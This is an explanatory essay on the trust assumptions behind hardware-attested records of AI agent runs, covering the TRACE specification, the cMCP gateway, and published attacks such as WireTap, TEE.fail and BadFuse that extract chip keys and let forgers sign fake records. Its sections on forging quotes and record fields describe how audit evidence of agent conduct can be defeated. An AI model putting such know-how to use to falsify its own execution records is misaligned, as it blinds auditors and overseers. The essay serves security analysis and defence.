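# Trust assumptions behind hardware-attested records of AI system execution

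## What a hardware-attested record is and what it asks you to assume

A hardware-attested record is a signed account of one run of an AI system, backed by evidence signed by a processor chip with its own key. The account includes details such as which model ran, on which machine, under which policy and with which tools. Someone who distrusts the company running the AI can check the company's account against the chip's evidence, which the company did not write.

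The general technique is called remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes uses ranging from admitting laptops to an office network to controlling power-grid equipment. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The technique has more recently been applied to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling outside tools, often with nobody approving each step.

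A valid signature on a hardware-attested record shows that the AI ran as described only if six other things are true. These concern the chip's key, the chip's measurements, physical control of the machine, the values a checker compares those measurements against, the link from measurement to output, and the public log that holds the records. The signature would verify just as well if any of them were false, so it is not evidence for any of them.

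### Why an ordinary log is not enough

Suppose a company lets an agent make payments. After a customer complains, the company gives an auditor a log of three tool calls, all permitted under company policy. The software that wrote the log is either the software being audited or a program on the same machine under the same administrators. Siddique (2026) observes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that such a log is exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it.

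*cMCP* (2026) is an open-source gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents reach tools. The gateway checks each tool call against a written policy. Its documentation lists three things that can go wrong. An administrator can swap the policy file after it is approved, and the check that should catch the swap runs on an operating system that the same administrator controls. Malicious code in the policy software can change a refusal to a permission in memory. Whoever holds the key that signs the log can rewrite it later and sign the new version.

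People often propose signing as the cure for untrustworthy logs, so the third failure is worth working through. It needs two pieces of cryptography.

A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 384 bits in the case of SHA-384. Change one character of the file and the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-384 hash. Comparing hashes is therefore as good as comparing files. Log-keepers also use hashes to chain entries together. If the entries are e₁, e₂ and so on, each link of the chain is

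hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining end to end. Altering the second entry changes h₂ and every later link, so the last link pins down the whole history.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the two match. A match shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the message is true or whose key was used. To learn whose key it was, the checker needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given company or device. Another certificate can identify the owner of the key that signed the first, and so on, until the chain reaches a key that the checker has already decided to accept.

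The company that keeps the log also holds the private key, so it can change the second payment, recompute h₂, h₃ and the rest, sign the new last link, and pass every check. Chaining and signing therefore protect a log against outsiders but not against its keeper, unless an outsider has saved the old last link or the key is stored where the keeper cannot use it. A public log is one way to make sure an outsider has the old link, and the chip is meant to stop the keeper from using the key.

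### How a chip comes to vouch for software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's workload that hardware isolates from the machine's operating system and from the people who operate the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six kinds. Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of one application, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Protecting the entire virtual machine suits an agent better because an existing service can be moved in as a whole, but it also puts much more code inside the protected area, along with any flaws in that code. The host is everything around the TEE that the operator controls, including software and firmware.

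Isolation alone would not help the auditor, who cannot see into the machine. So when the TEE starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement, m. On request the chip then signs a short statement:

q = Sign(chip's attestation key; m, firmware versions, d).

The result q is a quote, which AMD calls an attestation report. The field d is a small space that the software inside the TEE can fill with data of its choice. In the usual design, the software generates a fresh key pair, puts a hash of the public key into d, and from then on signs records with the private key. A reader can trace a record to the key that signed it, then to the quote, the chip's key, and the manufacturer's certificate. In cMCP the record-signing key never leaves the TEE. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a later edition of the gateway's documentation, adds that on AMD and Intel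 hardware a hash of the gateway's installed code, policy files and configuration also goes into d.

The chip, then, never sees a payment. It signs a statement about a program, and the program writes the statement about the payments.

In a typical boot sequence, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the read-only memory, because it is the bottom layer. Birkholz and colleagues call a component in that position a root of trust. The checker has to rely on someone's assurance about it, usually the manufacturer's.

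### Who does what when someone checks a record

In June 2026 the open-source project AgenTrust published *TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for records of this kind. The reference implementation of TRACE is cMCP. The specification came with an example record for a payments agent on an AMD SEV-SNP machine. The values are made up, but the example shows what a relying party would receive.

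The IETF architecture divides the work of checking among several roles, and the payments record has a candidate for each. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here a confidential virtual machine running on an AMD chip. Birkholz and colleagues split the attester into a target environment, which is measured, and an attesting environment, which measures it, and they require enough isolation between the two that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. The endorser is AMD, which issues a certificate vouching for the chip's key and therefore for how the chip measures. The reference value provider is whoever built the approved software, and it supplies the measurement that the software should produce. The verifier compares the quote with the endorsements and reference values and issues a verdict. The relying party, which is the auditor or perhaps a bank at the other end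 of the payment, acts on that verdict. Two "owner" roles cover the people who write the rules that the verifier and the relying party apply.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. The payments company could build the software, publish the reference values and run the verifier, leaving the chip maker as the only outsider.

The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In what the IETF calls the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier of its choice. In the passport model, the attester first obtains a verdict and then presents it to the relying party. The passport model is convenient because the relying party needs to accept only the verifier's key and can ignore the details of AMD's formats, but it also lets the attester's side pick the verifier. The TRACE example follows the passport model because its record already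 contains a verdict, though a reader who also obtains the underlying quote can repeat the check.

### The payments record, field by field

The record is an Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for claims about a device or program (IETF RFC 9711). It contains twelve fields.

| Field | Content in the example | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | TRACE version 0.1 | AgenTrust, as author of the rules for reading the rest |
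| iat | Time of issue, in seconds since 1970 | The software that wrote the record, and whatever clock it used |
| subject | The identity of the payments agent in production | The organisation that issues identities for that domain |
| model | Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, a version number, a hash of the weights | The software that wrote the record |
| runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, a measurement, an address on an AMD server | The chip, through its quote, and AMD, through its certificate |
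| policy | A hash of the policy files, the mode "enforce", a version number | The measured software that loaded the files |
| data_class | "confidential" | Whoever classified the data, normally the operator |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the list of tool calls, and a count of 3 | The measured software that handled the calls |
| build_provenance | A security grade for the build process, the builder, a hash | The build service |
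| appraisal | The verdict "affirming", with addresses for the verifier and its policy | The verifier |
| transparency | The address of an entry in a public registry | The registry's operator |
| cnf | The public key that belongs to the record | The chip, if the quote's field d commits to this key |

Hardware directly supports only the runtime entry and, in the best case, the key. Everything else in the record comes from software or an organisation. AgenTrust describes each field as independently verifiable, which seems too strong. An outsider can hash an approved policy file and compare the result with the record. But they have nothing outside the system to check the label "confidential" or the count of three calls against, so they have to infer that the measured software would record them correctly.

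The record's model entry is weaker evidence than it looks. Siddique says that a cMCP record currently covers the gateway: which tools the agent called, what the policy decided for each call, and which set of policy files was loaded. It does not cover the model, and covering the tool server's own answer is still future work. Forough and colleagues point out that a boundary around one component does not protect the rest of the pipeline, and their sketch of a protected agent leaves external tools and storage partly or wholly outside the boundary. A hash of the weights in the record is useful to an auditor only if measured code read the weights and computed the hash. Otherwise, a valid signature does not show that the hash matches the weights.

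The address under "runtime" shows a different confusion, between reference values and endorsements. The field's name, rim_uri, suggests a reference integrity manifest, which is a list of expected measurements. The address in the example instead leads to AMD's service for certificates about individual chips' keys. Such a certificate is an endorsement, and it can establish that a genuine AMD chip signed the quote. Because AMD did not build the payments software, the certificate doesn't show what that software should measure to, and an auditor still needs a reference value for it.

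The dates in the example also look inconsistent. The time of issue decodes to 23 June 2025, but the registry entry is stamped 23 June 2026. The model's version number, 20251001, looks like a date, and if it is, the record predates the model it names by more than three months. This is surely a slip in an illustration, but a chip-backed key would still sign a record with these dates, and the signature would verify.

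Two cMCP settings matter to anyone who receives a genuine record of this type. The first is the policy mode. In "enforcing" mode, the gateway blocks calls that the policy forbids. In "advisory" mode, it notes the refusal but lets the call through, so a genuine record may describe a policy that blocked nothing. The second setting is the platform. The gateway can run in a software mode without a TEE, which produces a record with a signature but no hardware proof. In the June edition of *cMCP*, automatic hardware detection fell back to software mode if it found no hardware. According to later AgenTrust documentation, the gateway does not start in that case unless developer mode is on.

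In the IETF's architecture, a verifier signs its verdicts, but the example's appraisal entry gives the word "affirming" and the verifier's address without the verifier's signature. As printed, the verdict depends on the same key as the rest of the record, so a careful relying party would ask the verifier directly or repeat the appraisal.

### Where TRACE stands

TRACE is a developer preview, and AgenTrust warns of breaking changes before version 1.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) notes that OPAQUE, the company leading TRACE, is a confidential computing vendor. OPAQUE (2026) says it lets organisations run AI on sensitive data with hardware isolation and verifiable evidence, so it sells the kind of infrastructure that TRACE records require. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit home for open-source projects,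 announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) took part in the development, and two of them are the endorsers whose keys the records depend on.

Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, is open about the commercial side. cMCP proposes a model in which anyone may produce evidence for free, and the business lies in being the authority that vouches for it. Siddique compares this to the certificate authorities behind secure websites and concedes that a commercial authority brings back some of the concentration that an open format should avoid. This doesn't make the format bad, but it matters for the verifier's role because Siddique hopes that relying parties will pay for a verifier.

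The project publishes a list of TRACE's limits. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports from the documentation that TRACE does not protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing and similar signals, and does not record a model's chain of thought. Mboizi adds that a record cannot prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. In July 2026 Siddique reported that the project had tested its checking software against genuine AMD and Intel quotes from two commercial clouds. The project was then still building the feature that enters each record in a public log, although the June example already has a field for it.

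TRACE stores hashes of a run's details in the record instead of the details themselves. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft from February 2026, instead defines a format for the entire conversation: user messages, model responses, tool calls with their inputs and results, system events, and the model's reasoning where it is available. The recording software signs all of this. The first of the draft's seven goals is that the recording someone presents is the same as the conversation that occurred, and the draft draws on the attestation architecture of RFC 9334 for evidence about how the recording was produced. The format is designed with regulators in mind. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the payment-card industry's rules call for logs that nobody can alter retroactively.

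The draft is a work in progress with an expiry date of 29 August 2026. It describes numeric timestamps as seconds in one passage and as milliseconds in another, so two programs that follow different passages would interpret the same timestamp differently by a factor of a thousand.

### Five properties a record can have

Whether you can rely on a record depends on five properties, and the same record can have some of them but lack others.

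A record is authentic if a genuine chip signed the evidence behind it, and accurate if its content matches what ran. The record in the payments example could be authentic but inaccurate if a real AMD chip signed a correct quote for software that then miscounted its tool calls.

Freshness means that the record's time is correct. For live checks, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the signed quote, which shows that the chip signed the quote after the nonce was sent. An auditor who opens a June record in December cannot use this method, because the nonce must be sent before the quote is signed. The alternatives are a trustworthy clock or identifiers that a third party issues at intervals to mark the current period. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs rely on an outside clock controlled by the host, and that even a fresh signature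 may cover values that the machine collected long before. By default, cMCP treats an attestation as current for 24 hours, so the quote supporting an evening payment's record may date from the night before.

Completeness means that no record is missing. Even if the record and the log both show three payments, the agent may have made a fourth through a route that leaves no record, or the operator may have withheld one session's record. Consistency means that every reader sees the same history. Without it, the auditor and the bank could see two different sets of records, each valid on its own. A reader can't verify either property from a single signed token, however good the chip, because the token doesn't show what other records should exist.

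### The argument in six premises

Anyone who accepts a hardware-attested record is accepting an argument, usually without writing it down. Written down, it goes like this.

1. The chip's signing key stays secret.
2. The chip reports truthfully what it loaded.
3. The machine is in trustworthy hands.
4. The reference measurements are right and the verifier is honest.
5. The measurement covers the AI system and is tied to its output.
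6. The log is append-only, the same for everyone, complete and watched.

Therefore: this AI system ran as the record says.

A quote's authenticity depends on the first premise, because anyone who obtains the key can sign a quote for any measurement, even on a machine with no TEE. The second premise rules out a chip that keeps its key safe but signs a false m. Given both, the auditor knows that some software with hash m started on a real chip, but can identify that software only by its hash, a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. The fourth premise links the hash to "the approved payments gateway", and the fifth links the gateway to the AI and its three tool calls. The sixth extends the result from one record to the history around it.

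The third premise is not independent of the first two, because someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the key or feed the chip false data. It is still a separate premise because the evidence for it comes from guards, locks and delivery papers rather than cryptography.

The sixth premise, which concerns the log, is needed to trust the time and registry address given in the example record. It is also needed to establish whether there were other payments, which an auditor nearly always wants to know. A reader who only wants to know which software handled this payment can rely mostly on premises 1 to 5.

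All six assumptions depend on a mathematical one, that nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. It is better supported than the others today, but records have to last for years and signature schemes weaken over time. According to the Linux Foundation, TII's contribution to TRACE includes protection against future quantum computers for this reason.

If a premise fails, the record no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. For example, the payments agent may have behaved correctly on a machine whose key leaked last spring, but the auditor can't tell from the record and has to take the company's word for it.

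Birkholz and colleagues treat trust as a choice someone makes about a system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system that can justify that choice. Security engineers often use a blunter version, in which a component is trusted if its failure would break the conclusion and trustworthy if it will not fail. Anyone who relies on the payments record trusts AMD's key in this sense, even if they have never heard of AMD. Whether the key is trustworthy depends on facts about chips and factories. The "trusted" in "trusted execution environment" means that the conclusion depends on the environment, but it is easily misread as meaning that the environment is trustworthy.

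The distinction also clarifies the claim, common among advocates of these records, that an auditor doesn't have to trust the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent. Siddique writes that a reader can check a cMCP record with "no operator trust required", and in the same article that the guarantee assumes an attacker without physical possession of the machine. Both statements can be true when the operator rents its servers from a cloud provider, because it then has no physical access to the hardware. If the operator owns the servers, it does have that access, and an auditor who relies on the third premise has to trust the operator not to use it for an attack.

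## The chip's signing key stays secret

The first premise is that only a genuine chip can use a signing key backed by the manufacturer's certificates. A valid certificate chain shows only that whoever signed the quote had the key, although Intel writes in *Infrastructure Setup*, its guide for operators of TDX servers, that a valid chain "guarantees" that a genuine Intel processor generated the quote. Since 2025, researchers have extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers and from one generation of AMD processors.

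### Where the keys come from

If a firmware flaw exposes a chip's one permanent signing key, no update can make the key secret again. AMD's first two versions of encrypted virtual machines had this weakness. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recall that an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key, and then forge reports for any firmware version.

AMD's current design, SEV-SNP, ties the key to the firmware. At the factory, AMD writes a secret s into each processor's fuses, which are memory cells that change permanently when written. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, derives the signing key from this secret. AMD calls the result the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. The derivation is a chain of hashes. Each layer of firmware has a security version v between 0 and 255, and the seed for each version comes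 from the one above it:

T₂₅₅ = s, Tᵥ₋₁ = H(Tᵥ).

The seed for version 7 is therefore s hashed 248 times, and the seed for version 6 is s hashed 249 times. Firmware at version 7 can compute version 6's seed with one more hash, but nobody can run the hash backwards from 6 to 7. If a flaw in version 6 exposes its seed, AMD releases version 7 and verifiers start to require it. The stolen seed is then useless against them, but only as long as s itself stays hidden.

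AMD also keeps an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for each VCEK, and a root key, which signs the intermediate key's certificate. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives both keys a 25-year lifetime and each product line its own root key, except for two lines that share one. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) add in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules. For cloud providers that don't want customers to see which physical chip they are on, AMD offers an alternative key, the VLEK, whose certificate leaves out the chip's identity. AMD holds the seeds for these keys.

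Intel's hierarchy has more steps. Each processor has a root provisioning key in its fuses. A provisioning certification key (PCK) is derived from such root secrets. It is specific to a server and its patch level, and Intel certifies it. The Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small protected program written by Intel, uses the PCK to certify an attestation key that belongs to another Intel program, the Quoting Enclave. Quotes are normally signed with that attestation key rather than the PCK. SGX and TDX both depend on the same Provisioning Certification Enclave, so a stolen PCK undermines both.

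AI models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own keys. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each GPU has a fused device identity key and derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA's root.

| Secret | Who holds it | What a thief could impersonate |
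|---|---|---|
| AMD root and intermediate keys | AMD | Any chip in the product line |
| AMD VLEK seed | AMD, on behalf of a cloud provider | Probably any of that provider's machines that use it |
| AMD fused chip secret | The chip, and probably AMD | One chip, at any firmware version |
| AMD VCEK | The chip's secure processor | One chip, at one firmware version |
| Intel root certificate key | Intel | Any Intel server |
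| Intel root provisioning key | The chip and, according to older documents, Intel | One processor, at any patch level |
| Intel PCK | The Provisioning Certification Enclave | One server, at one patch level |
| Intel attestation key | The Quoting Enclave | One server, for as long as verifiers accept the key |
| NVIDIA root key | NVIDIA | Any NVIDIA GPU with this feature |
| NVIDIA device identity key | The GPU | One GPU |
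| NVIDIA attestation key | The GPU | One GPU, with one version of its firmware |

### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

Intel's two enclaves are programs, and programs keep their data in main memory. The memory chips sit outside the processor, so the processor encrypts whatever it sends them. On current servers this encryption is deterministic. If K is the encryption key, a the address in memory and x the data, the memory chip receives

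c = E(K, a, x).

If the processor stores the same data at the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. Someone watching the connection between processor and memory can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when it repeats. The processor handles secret numbers while it computes a signature, and the pattern of repeats can reveal those numbers and therefore the private key.

The older SGX in Intel's PC processors encrypted memory better. It mixed in a value that changed on every write, so the same data looked different each time it was written. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. Its successor for servers dropped the changing value to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

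In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on SGX that monitors the memory connection. It needs physical access to the server and a device to do the monitoring. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the device costs less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting a machine's attestation key takes 45 minutes. The target was a third-generation Intel Xeon server with DDR4 memory. Newer servers use DDR5, so WireTap could reasonably have seemed to be a problem of ageing hardware.

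A month later, the group extended the method to DDR5 in an attack called TEE.fail, again for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

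WireTap had taken an attestation key. On the Intel server, TEE.fail took the PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys. The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's best rating, so it had every security update a verifier could ask for. With the PCK, the researchers certified attestation keys they had made outside any Quoting Enclave, then used them to sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on unprotected machines. They also built a bot that produced fake quotes.

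With the signing key, a forger could sign a quote whose measurement m is 96 zeros, and it would pass the signature check, which doesn't test whether m corresponds to real software. Comparing m with the reference values would catch the zeros, but it wouldn't catch a forger who copied the correct value, and the reference values for open software are public.

### What TEE.fail did on AMD

On AMD hardware, Chuang and colleagues instead took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They don't report taking a VCEK, which belongs to the separate secure processor, but the result may be just as bad for hardware-attested records.

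The record-signing key in the payments example is a key of this kind. A thief with a copy doesn't need to forge a quote, because the genuine quote already authenticates the key through the field d. The thief can do less damage than with a stolen PCK, since they can impersonate only that one gateway, with the measurement it really had. But they can still invent the tool calls, the policy decisions and the time of issue. *cMCP* requires that the key never leave the TEE, but this doesn't stop someone who can work out the key from the TEE's encrypted memory.

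AMD had already tried to close this channel by hiding encrypted memory from the host's software on its newest processors. Someone attached to the memory connection can still see the encrypted values, so Asad and colleagues' description of the channel as closed on hardware with this feature holds only for the host's software. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation because AMD, like Intel, does not intend its TEEs to stop physical attacks.

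A fix for processors already in use is unlikely. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so a fix requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for that hardware as unrealistic as of 2026.

### Borrowing someone else's GPU

A record of a large AI model's execution usually needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the normal arrangement, in which the relying party checks both a TDX quote for the virtual machine and NVIDIA's attestation report for the GPU. Because two different manufacturers' keys sign this evidence, it might seem that a forger would need to steal both.

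Chuang and colleagues got around NVIDIA's attestation without extracting an NVIDIA key. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it described their own. They then ran two applications, a notebook for writing code and a front end for a language model, without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

The trick works because a GPU's report is evidence only about the GPU. The relying party depends on measured software on the CPU side to fetch the report from the GPU that is actually attached and to send the model's work there. If the CPU's quote is forged, that software may not be running, and an attacker can supply a report from any real GPU. The GPU in the example withholds the keys for its encrypted connection until attestation succeeds, but this protects only work sent to it. The claim that a model ran on a protected GPU therefore also depends on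 the CPU's signing key, and a leak from Intel's side can let someone fake that claim even if every NVIDIA key stays secret.

### Stealing a root secret with software alone

WireTap and TEE.fail both require physical access to the machine. In May 2026 Shen and Qin published an attack that works without it on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware, both of which a cloud operator has. A server's remote-management controller can provide a way to replace the firmware.

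The attack combines two weaknesses. MilanLaunchy uses a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run the attacker's code on the AMD Secure Processor. AMD protected the sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and BadFuse exploits this to recover the fused secret s. From s, the attacker can compute the VCEK for every firmware version, including the newest, and sign reports that present the machine as fully patched.

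Shen and Qin told AMD about BadFuse in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that the company's 2021 firmware had already stopped.

That answer is adequate against MilanLaunchy alone. An attacker can still put the old firmware back on a Milan chip, but the chip will then derive an old VCEK, which a careful verifier will reject. BadFuse, however, shows that old firmware can reach s, which this defence assumes is impossible. Once the attacker has s, a verifier can no longer rely on the version number to detect old firmware. Shen and Qin seem to me to have the stronger argument. A verifier who agrees can refuse all Milan chips, since AMD's certificate for a VCEK names the product.

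In August 2024, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a root provisioning key from Intel processors. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* identifies the processors as Gemini Lake Celerons, low-end PC chips. Intel (2024) replied that the machines lacked current mitigations and that the researchers had physical access to them. Both points are fair, and the case is weaker evidence about servers than TEE.fail is.

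### What a thief can write in the payments record

Suppose someone has stolen a PCK from an Intel server, or the secret s from a Milan chip, and wants to forge a record of the payments agent. They look up the approved gateway's measurement and put it in a quote. They generate a key pair on a laptop, put the hash of the public key in d, and sign the quote with the stolen key. Then they use the matching private key to sign a record that lists three permitted tool calls, the policy mode "enforce" and any model they choose.

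When a verifier checks a record forged with a stolen signing key, it still finds a valid certificate chain, current firmware and the expected measurement, so it issues the verdict "affirming". The record is neither authentic nor a reliable account of what ran, because the attacker made up every field, although some may happen to be true.

A nonce doesn't stop a forger who has the key, because the forger can sign a new nonce as quickly as a chip can. A log doesn't help either, because it would preserve the forged record just as it would a real one.

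A leaked signing key is worse than a chip that keeps its key secret but signs a false measurement, because anyone with the key can forge signatures without the chip. The key is a short string that someone can copy, sell or keep for years.

### Why one key is enough

The table above gives the reach of most chip-level keys as a single machine. That limit helps only if the verifier checks which machine it is dealing with. Many verifiers accept any chip with a valid certificate and current firmware. For them, the first premise holds only if no key in any of those chips has leaked.

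If each of N chips has an independent chance p of having leaked its key, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With invented figures of p = 1 in 100,000 and N = 100,000 chips, this comes to about 63%. For a verifier that accepts only the payments company's own 20 servers, it is about 0.02%.

Even these figures understate the risk for the verifier that accepts everything, because they assume that keys leak only by chance. A forger can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre on another continent, even if the data centre's operators have done everything right.

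One defence against a stolen signing key is to accept quotes only from chips on a list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine sits in a known cloud. These networks are especially exposed because many let any machine join if it presents a valid quote. However, someone has to maintain the list, and cloud customers often don't know which chip they will get. A list also doesn't work with AMD's VLEK, which is designed to hide the chip's identity. If the payments company owns the 20 servers and the auditor distrusts the company, a list of those servers gives the auditor no extra protection.

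### Revocation and renewal

Once a manufacturer learns that a key has leaked, it can put the key's certificate on a revocation list, a signed list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel updated its lists and asked verifiers to fetch a copy issued after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after it had publicly acknowledged the attack. A verifier using the new list should reject the TEE.fail bot's quotes, but one using an old list would still accept them. The sample checking tool that came with the bot used a stored copy from before the change.

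This was close to the easiest case for revocation, because the researchers had reported the attack themselves and their bot was using the key in public. Verifiers still accepted the key for days, and those that didn't refresh their revocation lists accepted it for longer.

AMD's system looks less suited to withdrawing a single chip's key. AMD publishes one revocation list per product line, in the standard internet format, which identifies revoked certificates by serial number. But AMD's specification gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so the list seems unable to single out one chip. AMD could revoke the intermediate key, but this would invalidate every chip in the line. Asad and colleagues tell verifiers to check the list for revoked VCEKs, but the list may not be able to show them. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a compromised chip, but each one already issued lasts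 seven years, and verifiers may keep copies. Verifiers can also keep their own lists of chips to refuse.

Manufacturers can also renew keys. When Intel fixes a serious flaw, it carries out a TCB Recovery (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on). Updated machines get new PCKs for the new patch level, and verifiers can then reject the old level. AMD uses version numbers for the same purpose. Renewal works well if the thief exploited the flaw that the update repairs and took only a derived key. It fails against someone who has s, because they can compute the next key too. It also gives little protection against TEE.fail, since a thief who still has the server can repeat the attack after the update.

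Theft is harder to deal with when it goes unnoticed, because nobody can revoke a key without knowing it was stolen. A forged quote carries the same kind of signature as a genuine one, so reading it won't reveal the theft. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it, but a careful forger gives them little reason to suspect anything. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's user forum, Elod raises a case that no update policy covers, in which someone attacks a processor months or years before its buyer installs it, for instance before selling it second-hand, and uses the key later. Elod asks whether Intel's recovery procedures, followed by a physical inspection and a lock on the machine, would be enough to trust it again. The answer depends on which secret the earlier owner took, and the buyer has no way to find out.

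A leaked key also makes the chip's older records uncertain, because a thief can use it to sign a new record with last year's date. Once a leak is known, someone has to decide which of the older records to accept.

### The manufacturer's copy

Everyone who relies on these records also trusts the manufacturer not to forge them. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in AMD.

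A manufacturer could forge a quote without any chip's secret key. It could generate a new key pair, use its root key to certify the pair as a genuine processor's, and sign the quote with the new private key. No fuse design can prevent this, because the root key can certify any key.

The manufacturer may also be able to recompute the keys of chips it has sold. In AMD's case this is an inference, though I think a strong one. AMD's service generates each VCEK certificate on request, for a given chip and combination of firmware versions, rather than storing it. For Milan there are about 537 million possible combinations per chip, and the specification lets customers request certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. (One of the specification's tables contradicts this and lists an error for versions beyond the latest.) Computing a public key of this type requires the private key,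 so AMD's service must have access to each chip's secret or an equivalent, even if it stays inside a hardware security module.

The evidence on Intel is more mixed. heise online reports, based on older documentation, that Intel generates each root provisioning key, writes it into the processor and stores a copy, but that Intel no longer publishes anything about this key. Safeheron, which sells software for safeguarding digital assets, also describes an Intel database of all these keys. For servers with several processors, Intel keeps the root keys if the operator registers the server directly, but discards them after deriving the PCK if the operator uses the certificate service instead. The certificate's CachedKeys field shows a relying party which happened, but the party has to take Intel's word for the deletion.

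Intel says it removes all traces of the chip's second fused secret, the root seal key, after manufacture. This offers limited protection, because TEE.fail showed that anyone who has a PCK can certify a new attestation key. Removing the seal key may still prevent Intel from recovering an attestation key that a Quoting Enclave already has, if that key derives from the seal key, as Danko, another forum user, understood from a paper on Intel's scheme.

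If a manufacturer can do these things, a court or a security service might order it to, perhaps in secret, or a dishonest employee might do them unasked. These scenarios are conjecture. The design makes forging a quote possible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done it this way. How much the risk matters also depends heavily on who is checking the records. An auditor checking three payments can probably ignore it, but a government verifying which AI systems a company in a rival country has run can't if the chip maker answers to that rival's courts.

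## The chip reports truthfully what it loaded

The second premise is that the chip measures the software it actually loaded and then keeps the host from changing that software while it runs. If either part fails, the chip can sign a false statement even though its signing key is safe. The quote still has a real chip's signature and valid manufacturer's certificates, but the payments record may come from software that nobody approved.

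From autumn 2025 to November 2026, researchers published at least eight attacks against this premise on AMD and Intel servers. Most needed no physical access to the machine.

### How the chip takes a launch measurement

A host program called the hypervisor creates each virtual machine and loads the first software into its memory. With SEV-SNP, the chip hashes these initial memory contents as part of creating the machine (Dohrmann 2024, *All Your Secrets Belong To Us*). This hash is the launch measurement, the m in the quote.

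According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), the AMD Secure Processor then stores m in the server's ordinary main memory, using one page per virtual machine and encrypting it with a new key generated each time the server boots. The same page holds a setting that controls whether the hypervisor may debug the virtual machine. When the software inside requests a quote, the secure processor signs the 48-byte measurement from this page without measuring anything again. A quote from a virtual machine that has run for three months is therefore true only if nobody has altered those 48 bytes in the meantime.

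A page ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table, protects them. It has an entry for every four-kilobyte page of memory, recording who owns the page and what they may do with it, and hardware checks it whenever anything on the server accesses main memory. Encryption alone would not be enough, because someone who can write to the page that holds the measurement can put back encrypted bytes they copied earlier, and Schlüter and colleagues found no integrity check on that page other than the table. The table is also in main memory, so some of its entries protect the table itself. This works only if the table starts out correct, and the hypervisor can write to it until the secure processor has filled it in.

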